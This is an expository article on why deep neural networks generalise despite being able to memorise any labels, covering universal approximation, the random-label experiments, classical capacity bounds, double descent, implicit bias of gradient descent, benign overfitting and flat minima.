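# Why deep networks generalise although they can fit anything

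## What networks can represent, and why their success was a puzzle

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's ability to give correct answers on data it was not trained on. Deep neural networks, the models behind current image recognition, translation and chatbots, usually generalise well enough to be useful, but researchers disagree about why. Their success is puzzling because a typical network can reproduce almost any pattern in its training data, including accidental ones. According to textbook statistics, a model this flexible should memorise its training examples and do badly on everything else.

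A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel in a colour image, which passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. One common activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers in the sums and the added constants are the network's weights, and the arrangement of layers and connections is its architecture. For a fixed architecture, each setting of the weights gives one function, and the range of functions the architecture can produce is its expressivity.

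Training sets the network's weights, usually by gradient descent. This method starts from random weights and compares the network's outputs with the correct labels on a set of examples, the training set. The size of the mismatch is the loss. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The method moves every weight a small step in its direction, then repeats the process many thousands of times. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The procedure uses no data from outside the training set.

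A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong after training. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. Nobody can compute the true error exactly, so practitioners estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples they held back from training. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. A small gap does not by itself make a model accurate, since a model that guesses at random among ten classes has an error of about 90% on both training and test examples. The definition also assumes that old and new examples come independently from the same source. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical study of the problem, treats this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though not the one at issue in the puzzle.

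### Universal approximation

The best-known result about what networks can represent is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko proved a version in 1989, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved another in the same year, for activations that rise smoothly from 0 to 1. For any continuous function g on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) stays within ε of g at every point of the region. In 1993 Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken showed that the theorem holds for a continuous activation if and only if that activation is not a polynomial (UC San Diego, *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*).

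*Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, uses a simple one-dimensional construction to show why such a result is plausible. Its units output 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. If g is defined between 0 and 1 and its slope never exceeds M, the construction divides the interval into pieces of length ε/M. For each piece, it takes a unit that switches on at the left end and subtracts one that switches on at the right end, which gives a bump equal to 1 on that piece and 0 everywhere else. It then scales each bump to the value of g at the left end of its piece and adds the bumps together. Within a piece g can move by at most M × ε/M = ε, so the sum is never off by more than ε. Neighbouring bumps share an edge, and one unit per edge is enough, so the construction needs about M/ε units. For a slope of at most 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is a thousand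 units.

The same idea works with more inputs, but the pieces become boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each box spans a tenth of the range in every direction, a function of two inputs needs a hundred boxes and a function of ten inputs needs ten billion. A small colour image has more than two thousand inputs. Sutherland notes that arbitrary continuous functions require this exponential growth, so a different proof would not avoid it. No single width of hidden layer therefore suffices for every continuous function. Depth can sharply reduce the required size for some functions, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

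The theorem also doesn't cover how to find the weights. Finding the best weights is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm does it in reasonable time in the worst case), even for a single ReLU unit under squared loss. Most important here, the theorem is about approximating a function g that is given in full. In learning, we have only a finite list of examples, and the question is what the network will do between and beyond them. Sutherland points out that decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, are also universal approximators, yet people rarely claim that decision trees can do anything.

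### Memorising a finite sample

Networks are trained on finitely many examples, so a more practical question is how large a network must be to reproduce any labels on n given points. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on any n distinct points with d inputs each.

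The proof is short. We first choose d weights that project the points onto a line so that no two land on the same spot, and number the points from left to right. We then place n ReLU units along the line, with the first unit's threshold just to the left of point 1, the second's between points 1 and 2, and so on. Only the first unit is active at point 1, so we can set its output weight to produce the first label. At point 2 the first two units are active. The first unit's output weight is already fixed, so we set the second's to make up the remaining difference. We continue in this way to the last point, without changing the output at earlier points. The network has d projection weights, n thresholds and n output weights.

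CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, has 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues cropped them to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers per image. A network with 102,352 weights would be enough to memorise any labelling of these images. One of the networks they trained had 1,649,402 weights, about sixteen times as many. A network with more weights than it needs to fit its training set is called overparameterised, and fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels, is called interpolation.

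### Why an inductive bias is unavoidable

So the training data cannot determine the function. For example, a function that takes three yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. It assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. If a learner has seen that the output is 1 for 011 and 0 for 000, 001, 010 and 100, the outputs for 101, 110 and 111 are still unknown, so 2³ = 8 functions agree with these five cases.

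One of the eight functions is "at least two inputs are on", which outputs 1 on all three unseen cases. Another is "the second and third inputs are both on", which outputs 0, 0 and 1. A third is "exactly two inputs are on", which outputs 1, 1 and 0. On each unseen case, four of the eight functions output 1 and four output 0. The data support neither answer, so a learner that treated all fitting functions alike could only guess at random.

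This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learning method, however sophisticated, is right on exactly half of the unseen cases. A method that beats chance on some targets does worse than chance on others. Any learner that makes predictions must therefore prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well, and whatever causes that preference is its inductive bias. Favouring "at least two inputs are on" because it treats the inputs alike is one such bias, and it is reasonable in a world with such symmetries.

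Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish two forms of inductive bias. A method may restrict its choice to certain functions from the outset, such as straight lines when fitting a scatter of points. Or it may allow every function and rank them by preference, which is a soft inductive bias. A large network is almost unrestricted, at least on the training set, since it can represent every labelling. If such a network generalises, it must have a preference that suits the data.

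### The classical guarantee and its failure

Classical learning theory put its trust in restriction. The reasoning begins with a single function, chosen before anyone has looked at the data. The chance that its error on n random examples falls short of its true error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Training, however, chooses the function after seeing the data, and may choose precisely the one whose training error flatters it most. To be safe, the guarantee has to hold for all the candidates at once. If the class of candidates H has |H| members, the chances of failure add up to at most |H| × exp(−2nε²). Set this sum equal to a small probability δ, solve for ε, and the result is the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

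gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound improves with more data and gets worse with more candidates, but it depends only on the logarithm of their number, so a few thousand examples keep it small even for a class of a million functions. But a neural network has far more candidates. With 1.65 million weights stored in 32 bits each, it has 2 to the power of about 52.8 million possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 36.6 million. With n = 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is √(36.6 million / 100,000), or about 19. An error is a proportion and cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee that it exceeds the training error by no more than 19 is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

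A loose constant does not explain the shortfall. To bring the bound down to a gap of ten percentage points, we would need about 1.8 billion images with this network, or a network of at most 44 weights with these images.

For classes with infinitely many functions, the usual measure is instead the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that a class of yes-or-no classifiers has this kind of uniform guarantee, valid for every possible source of data, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is related to the number of weights but need not equal it. The functions "sign of sin(θx)" have a single adjustable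 number, θ, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can produce any pattern of labels on suitable points.

For networks, the VC dimension gives no better a guarantee than the finite count. The memorisation result implies that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights has a VC dimension of at least n, so the number of examples it can label arbitrarily grows with the number of weights. The universal approximation theorem implies that the class of one-hidden-layer networks of every width has an infinite VC dimension, so the flexibility that makes networks attractive as approximators also removes the classical reason for trusting them.

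### The random-label experiment

An obvious reply was that a network's effective capacity, the set of functions gradient descent actually reaches from a random start, may be far smaller than its nominal capacity, the set it can represent with some setting of its weights. If training only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset of functions, the classical theory applies to that subset and the puzzle disappears.

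Zhang and colleagues tested the reply directly. They trained several standard architectures on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. They kept everything else the same, including the settings of the training algorithm. They also switched the usual regularisers on and off. These are methods added to reduce overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random cropping of the images, or dropout (disabling random units during training).

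| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, regularisers on | Test accuracy, regularisers off | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 83.00% | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
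| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

(For the small Inception and AlexNet, "on" means random cropping and weight decay; for the other three it means weight decay alone. The random-label runs used neither.)

With the regularisers off, all of these networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set with the true labels. They also reached 100% or close to it on random labels, which gave them no pattern to learn, and their test accuracy was then 10%, the same as guessing. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor and required no change of settings.

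The team then altered the images themselves. In one version they applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every training and test image, in another they gave each image its own random rearrangement, and in a third they replaced the pixels with random noise. A shared rearrangement keeps all the information in the images, and the order of the pixels doesn't matter in a fully connected network because every unit receives every pixel. Separate rearrangements destroy nearly all the structure. The convolutional network is designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, but it still reached zero training error in every case.

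On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, the larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.20% of random training labels with regularisers off, and 91.18% even with weight decay and dropout on. With true labels, its test accuracy was 77.84% with all regularisers and 59.80% with none. This 18-point difference is considerable in practice, but guessing would score only 0.1%, so most of the generalisation was present without any regulariser. Weight decay did prevent one network, the small AlexNet, from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10.

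The two runs of the small Inception network used the same architecture, number of weights, algorithm and settings, but the generalisation gap went from 14 points to 90. A quantity that was the same in both runs cannot explain the difference. This rules out nominal capacity as the explanation, whether it is measured by the number of weights or by the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues spell out an argument that rules out effective capacity too. If training could only reach a class of low capacity, the gap would have to be small for every source of data, including random labels. No network can predict random labels on new examples better than chance, so a small gap would mean that the network also failed on the training set. It fitted the training set, so the class of functions that training can reach is large.

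Two explanations related to the capacity argument also fail. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels on the given inputs. The experiment tests almost exactly this, and for these networks the value is close to the maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much replacing a single example can change the outcome of training. It is a property of the algorithm under the worst possible data, so it is the same for true and random labels.

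The experiment is compatible with any explanation in which the network can represent bad functions, and would learn one if nothing better fit the data, but does not end up with one when a better function fits. This tendency may come from the algorithm or from the architecture. The experiment is also compatible with guarantees that depend on the labels or on the particular function that training produced. The table contains a strong hint that architecture matters. The three-layer fully connected network has slightly more weights than the small Inception network, and both fit the true training labels perfectly, yet the fully connected network scores 52% on new images and the Inception network 86%.

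A network can also learn something from data whose labels are random. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved under simplifying assumptions, and observed on real images, that the weights of the first layer align with the main directions of variation in the images. In one of their experiments, a network trained on 20,000 randomly labelled images then learned a fresh set of images faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. The effect reversed with different starting weights and a different number of random classes. The images keep their structure when the labels are random, and the network evidently adapts to that structure while it memorises the labels.

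### Interpolation of noisy data

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on data in which only some of the labels were random. The networks still fitted every label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance level. These networks had memorised the false labels and also learned the real pattern.

Such cases are a problem for classical guarantees. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability q. An interpolating model has zero training error but a true error of at least q, so its generalisation gap is at least q however much data it is trained on. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, the gap is at least ten percentage points, whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. A theorem implying that the gap vanishes for this learner would be false, which is why Sterkenburg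 and colleagues hold that no refinement of the uniform guarantee can make it work for interpolating models on noisy data.

However, this argument concerns the gap, while users care about the true error. A model with a true error of exactly q would be perfect for practical purposes and still have a gap of q. When the labels have almost no noise, q is close to zero and the argument has little force. The argument shows that an interpolating model's low training error is no longer evidence of how well it performs, but not that it performs poorly. The phenomenon is called "benign interpolation" because such models get good test results.

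### Double descent

In the textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as the number of weights grows. A model that is too small misses real patterns (underfitting), one that is too large picks up accidental ones (overfitting), and the best size lies between them. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to larger models than textbooks consider. The test error followed the U up to a peak and then fell again.

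Their clearest case is a random features model, in effect a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Its error on new digits peaked at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit every training example and its predictions on new digits were worthless. With more features the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. A two-layer network trained in full on 4,000 digits behaved similarly. Its threshold was at about 40,000 weights, one for each combination of image and class, which takes about fifty hidden units.

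Their explanation is that at the threshold essentially one function in the class fits all the data, and it has to bend sharply to pass through every point. Past the threshold many functions fit, and the learner can choose a smoother one. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, the overall size (norm) of the coefficients was 695 for a fit with 40 random features and 159 for a fit with 4,000, which also looked smoother. The second descent therefore depends on a method that chooses the small-norm fit from those available. This idea is central to the view that the training algorithm explains why networks generalise.

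Nakkiran and colleagues then demonstrated the effect in modern deep networks. In one experiment, reviewed in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they trained an 18-layer network (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately made wrong. The peak appeared when they varied the size of the network, and also when they kept the size constant and varied the length of training. To unify these cases, they defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The peak occurs where this number is close to the number of training examples. Adding data can therefore move a model from well past this threshold back to it and make the test error worse, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes.

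Researchers disagree about how much importance to give double descent. Similar curves appear in physicists' work from the 1990s, and Belkin and colleagues also found the shape in decision trees, so it is neither new nor specific to deep learning. It is strongest where researchers add label noise, and weaker with early stopping, the common practice of ending training before the fit is complete. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size. Belkin and colleagues thought that networks for ImageNet might be below the interpolation threshold, because they estimated that fitting the training data exactly would take about a billion weights. That estimate seems too high, since the Inception V3 network fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with some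 tens of millions of weights. The estimate relies on a rule of one weight per example and class, which describes the two-layer network on MNIST but does not seem to carry over to deep networks.

A more basic objection is that the horizontal axis combines different ways of enlarging a model. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined the cases outside deep learning. In the experiment with trees, the horizontal axis of the original plot shows the number of leaves in a single tree until the tree can grow no further, and then the number of trees in an averaged forest. Increasing either number alone gives an ordinary curve with one descent, and the second descent begins exactly where the plot switches from leaves to trees. By switching earlier or later, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it. Linear regression has a similar but less obvious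 switch. Beyond the threshold, additional features no longer add fitted dimensions and only improve the basis used by a model of constant size.

They then replaced the raw count of parameters with an effective one. All the methods in question predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest and multiplied by the number of training examples, n. For a method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples, the result is n/k. With 10,000 examples, copying the single nearest label uses 10,000 effective parameters, and averaging a hundred labels uses 100. On new inputs, the effective number stopped rising at the threshold and then fell. When they plotted test error against this number, the curve was U-shaped again.

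Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) partly fills this gap. It approximates each small step of training by a linear one, so that a network's prediction also becomes a weighted sum of training labels, and applies the measure to networks with one hidden layer that learned to tell cats from dogs. Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on new ones. The method requires the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues expect to be impractical for very large networks, so the objection remains a conjecture for deep networks of practical size. Even where the objection holds, one can compute the measure only after training the model. The results establish that larger models can end up smoother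 on new inputs, but the reason is still unknown.

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained five-layer convolutional networks of varying width on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels randomised. Single networks showed the double descent peak, but an average over many networks, sampled to approximate all the weight settings that are plausible given the data, showed no pronounced peak. When all the labels were random, a single network near the threshold had a test loss of 8.66, while the average had a loss of 2.30, the same as assigning equal probability to all ten classes. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on one arbitrary fit among many that disagree. The evidence is limited to small convolutional networks and an approximate average, and Cheng and Spiegel consider the general cause of double descent not yet well understood.

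The disputes over the curve do not affect Belkin and colleagues' original point that the size of a class of functions need not reflect how well the function that training picks from it suits the problem. There are four current explanations for why the chosen function suits the problem. The first is that gradient descent tends to find, among the functions that fit the data, those that generalise. The second is that the architecture makes a simple fit likely whatever the training algorithm, because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. The third is that no new explanation is needed, because ordinary learning theory covers the case once one measures the complexity of the function found instead of counting the functions available. The fourth is that the structure of the data happens to match what networks fit easily.

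## The view that the training algorithm selects solutions that generalise

Weight settings that fit the training data but predict badly are easy to produce. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on several thousand correctly labelled images and extra images with wrong labels. The networks fitted the correct images but generalised poorly. Gradient descent on the correct images alone could end at the same weights, since they fit those images, but in practice it ends elsewhere. One explanation is that the way gradient descent moves through the space of weights leads it to solutions that generalise better.

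A preference of this kind, which comes from the training algorithm and not from an added penalty, is called the optimiser's implicit bias or, in many papers, implicit regularisation. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Neyshabur and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015, after enlarging networks beyond the size needed to fit MNIST and CIFAR-10 and finding that the test error kept falling. Limited size did not seem to be preventing overfitting, so they suggested that the training was. Since then the case for the idea has rested mainly on simple models, for which mathematicians can prove which solution gradient descent reaches.

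### The solution of smallest norm

The simplest case is a linear model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the label 5. The model fits this example whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the solutions form a line in the plane of weights. The line contains (1, 2), (1.8, 1.6) and (5, 0).

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is (prediction − 5) × (1, 2). Every step therefore moves the weights along (1, 2), by an amount that depends on the error. From a start at (0, 0), the weights are always some multiple c of (1, 2) and the prediction is 5c, so training ends at c = 1 with weights (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the error halves each time, and the weights pass through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and so on. From a start at (1, 0), the weights are (1 + c, 2c) and the prediction is 1 + 5c, so training ends at c = 0.8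 with weights (1.8, 1.6). Gradient descent never reaches (5, 0) from either start, because the weights would have to change by (5, 0) or (4, 0), and neither is a multiple of (1, 2).

The norm of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is about 2.24 for (1, 2), 2.41 for (1.8, 1.6) and 5 for (5, 0), and no fitting solution has a smaller norm than (1, 2). Training from zero also reaches the fitting solution with the smallest norm for any other number of weights and examples. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of those inputs. Any other fitting solution differs from the final one by a vector v that is perpendicular to every training input, since otherwise it would change a prediction. This makes v perpendicular to the final weights too, so by Pythagoras' theorem the other solution's squared norm is larger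 by the squared length of v. SGD ends at the same point, because its steps on random batches also add only multiples of training inputs.

From any other starting point, gradient descent reaches the fitting solution closest to that point. In the example, the starting point (1, 0) is the sum of (0.2, 0.4), which lies along the training input, and (0.8, −0.4), which is perpendicular to it. Gradient descent never changes the perpendicular part, so it ends at (1.8, 1.6), which is (1, 2) plus (0.8, −0.4). The part of the starting weights that training leaves unchanged also matters in deep networks.

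This derivation identifies the solution but does not show that it predicts well. For the new input (1, 0), the three solutions predict 1, 1.8 and 5. If the true rule is "five times the first input", the smallest-norm solution is badly wrong. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to the whole approach. Classical theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a class of models to generalisation, but they know of none that connects the low norm of an individual model to generalisation. In their view, calling such a model "simple" relies on an unstated assumption about the data.

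### Classification and the maximum margin

For classification the argument has to change, because the usual loss has no minimum. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the model answers with the sign of w·x (the weighted sum of the inputs), and some w classifies every training example correctly. Let m be the label times w·x, which is positive when the answer is right. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Once every training example is classified correctly, doubling the weights doubles every m and lowers the loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow forever. This growth doesn't change the model's answers, which depend only on the direction of w.

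Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this direction converges to the one with the maximum margin, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. After t steps the weights are ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, where ŵ is the vector of smallest norm that gives m ≥ 1 on every example. The smallest norm therefore appears again, although the loss includes neither the norm nor the margin. The theorem holds from any starting point because the weights grow until their initial values are negligible in comparison.

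The proof uses the shape of the loss. When m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and so is the strength of an example's effect on the weights. An example with m = 10 therefore affects the weights about 22,000 times as strongly as one with m = 20. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary have any influence, and the weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin solution.

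The margin approaches its maximum very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the margin's distance from its maximum falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Between step one thousand and step one million, the loss drops a thousandfold while that distance halves. This may help explain why networks often keep improving on new data long after they stop making training errors.

The link to generalisation is stronger in classification than in regression. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* points out that standard margin bounds imply good generalisation for a linear model with a large margin, so the two results together explain the model's success.

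The argument in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) covers only data that a linear model can separate, and its guarantee is only as strong as the margin the data allow. The argument also depends on the algorithm, and Soudry and colleagues stress that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, instead maximises a margin based on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

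### Low rank in matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation is a step closer to a deep network. The task is to complete a table, such as viewers' ratings of films, from a few known entries. The known entries are the training set and the missing ones are the test set. This is feasible when the table has low rank, which means that every row is a combination of the same few patterns. In a table of rank 1, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row.

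If gradient descent adjusts the entries of the table directly, starting from zero, the missing entries stay at zero because the loss does not depend on them. This solution has the smallest norm, but it is useless for predicting the missing entries. We can instead write the table as a product of two matrices, W = W₂W₁, and train both factors, which is equivalent to training a two-layer network without activations. If the factors are large enough, the product can still equal any table, but each weight now affects many entries. Gunasekar and colleagues found in 2017 that gradient descent on the factors, with small steps and starting near zero, tends to produce tables of low rank, and so recovers the missing entries when the true table has low rank. The algorithm and the set of possible tables are the same in both cases, so the bias must come from the algorithm combined with the way the weights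 produce the function.

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that the process minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns. Arora and colleagues later found that products of more than two matrices recover low-rank tables more accurately, and conjectured that no norm describes the bias. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) settled the dispute in Arora's favour with a two-by-two table. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0, and the top left entry, z, is missing.

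Every completion of this table has rank 2, and its two singular values multiply to 1. At z = 0 both are 1. At z = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the table is close to rank 1, and it gets closer as z grows. Minimising a norm would keep z within a bounded range, and the common norms would make it exactly 0. Razin and Cohen proved that, with probability at least one half, gradient descent with infinitely small steps from a small random start drives z towards infinity as the loss goes to zero. Every norm then grows without limit while the table approaches rank 1.

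They saw a similar tendency towards low rank in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain kind of non-linear network, and suggested that it may be the key to generalisation in deep learning. But nobody has settled what rank would mean for an image classifier, although it is well defined for a table. The result also undermines the hope that finding the right norm would let the linear theory carry over.

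### When fitting noise does little harm

Smallest-norm solutions also offer an explanation of benign interpolation. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a linear model that fits every noisy label exactly can still predict almost as well as the best linear model. This depends on how the inputs vary, which is usually a lot in some directions and very little in others. The fitted model is the sum of a simple part, which uses the few high-variance directions to predict, and a spiky part, which uses the many low-variance directions to fit the noise in each label.

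A numerical example shows why the spikes can be harmless. It uses 1,000 training examples whose inputs have ten strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 0.00001. The weak components of an input are individually tiny, but their combined squared length is about 10. For two different inputs, the inner product of the weak components is typically only about 0.01, because a million random terms nearly cancel. A correction along one example's weak components that shifts its own prediction by 1 therefore shifts the prediction for another input by about 0.001. A thousand such corrections with random signs add up to about 0.03. The model fits all of the noise in the training labels, but the spikes shift a new prediction by only about 3% of the noise's typical size.

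The theorem makes this precise. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances in the different directions, and n the number of examples. For the directions after the first k, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks:

r_k = (sum of the remaining λ) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of the remaining λ)² / (sum of the remaining λ²).

Both equal the number of remaining directions when these all have the same variance. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Then the extra error from noise is, up to constant factors, the noise variance times

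k*/n + n/R_(k*).

In the example, k* is 10, and the sum is 10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.011. The first term is the ordinary error from estimating ten weights from noisy data, and the second is the error from the spikes. The total variance in all directions, divided by the variance in the strongest, must also be small compared with n, or the model distorts the real pattern. So the weak directions must far outnumber the examples but be weak enough that the model still learns the real pattern. If there are exactly as many directions as examples, all equally strong, the noise causes large errors, as at the peak of double descent.

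These conditions are hard to meet when the data have infinitely many directions. If the variance in the k-th direction falls off as 1/k^α, with a logarithmic correction, fitting noise is benign only when α = 1 and the correction is suitable. If the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, fitting noise is benign for many more patterns of variance. Gradient descent behaves the same way in both cases, and whether its solution is good depends on the data.

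Bartlett and colleagues are cautious about applying their theorem to deep networks. Very wide networks with suitable starting weights, a setting they call "somewhat unrealistic", behave during training almost like linear models with a huge number of directions. Even there the theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes that the inputs are built from independent components. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) considers solutions that minimise norms other than the usual one, and shows that whether overfitting is benign can differ greatly between data with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and other data.

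### The order of learning

Gradient descent also learns some patterns sooner than others. In linear regression starting from zero weights, t steps of size η move the weights along a direction of variance s a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)^t of the way to their final value. After 50 steps with η = 0.1, the weights have moved 99.5% of the way along a direction of variance 1, but only 5% along one of variance 0.01. Stopping early therefore keeps the strong patterns and leaves out most of the weak ones, which avoids fitting much of the noise. Ali and colleagues proved in 2019 that stopping early has exactly the same effect as a particular penalty on the weights, which weakens as training continues.

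Experiments point to something similar in deep networks. Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks fit low-frequency (slowly varying) components of a function before high-frequency ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained on partly mislabelled data learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. This fits well with the success of early stopping.

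The order in which a network learns different directions does less to explain why it generalises after it has fitted all its training data. In the linear case, training ends at the solution of smallest norm whatever the order. The order can also reverse, as on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock), where a network may fit its training set early and generalise only much later, which is called grokking. When Fan and colleagues extended training on such a task from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed but the test accuracy rose sharply.

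### Flat minima

A different proposal, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made in 1997, is that flat minima should generalise better. A minimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change lowers the training loss. It is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains that the weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits of precision, so the model has a shorter description and is simpler in that sense. Another argument is based on margins. If small changes to the weights do not alter the model's answers on the training examples, the decision boundary cannot run very close to those examples.

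In 2016 Keskar and colleagues found that SGD with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results than SGD with small ones. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the full gradient, and the natural interpretation was that this noise moves the weights out of sharp minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is designed to find flat minima by minimising the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights, also improves test accuracy on many tasks.

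Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum as sharp as we like without changing any prediction, so flatness in this simple sense cannot be what causes generalisation. For example, a network with a single ReLU unit that computes a × ReLU(bx) gives the same function with a = 1, b = 1 as with a = 100, b = 0.01. For an input of 1, adding 0.1 to b changes the output from 1 to 1.1 with the first setting and from 1 to 11 with the second.

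The usual reply is to measure flatness relative to the size of the weights. If we increase b by 10% instead of by 0.1, the output goes from 1 to 1.1 in both cases. Others have looked for measures that rescaling cannot change, including one from information geometry by Jang and colleagues, which *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites. These approaches address the problem with units, but they don't establish whether flat solutions generalise better, and the evidence on that is mixed. One large comparison by Jiang and colleagues found flatness measures to be among the most promising predictors of generalisation, while a later study by Andriushchenko and colleagues found cases where flatness and generalisation were negatively correlated. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

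Fan and colleagues found a more systematic exception by varying the amount of data. They trained one set of networks on just 60 MNIST digits and another on all 60,000, then compared both on the loss for the 60 digits alone. From each solution they moved in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, and measured how far they could go before the loss passed a threshold. The networks trained on 60 digits were in much flatter minima, yet a fully connected network scored only 67.5% on new digits after training on 60 examples, compared with 97.7% after training on all of them. The best solutions for the small data set are therefore sharp, and gradient descent does not find them until there is enough data that the flat but poor solutions no longer fit.

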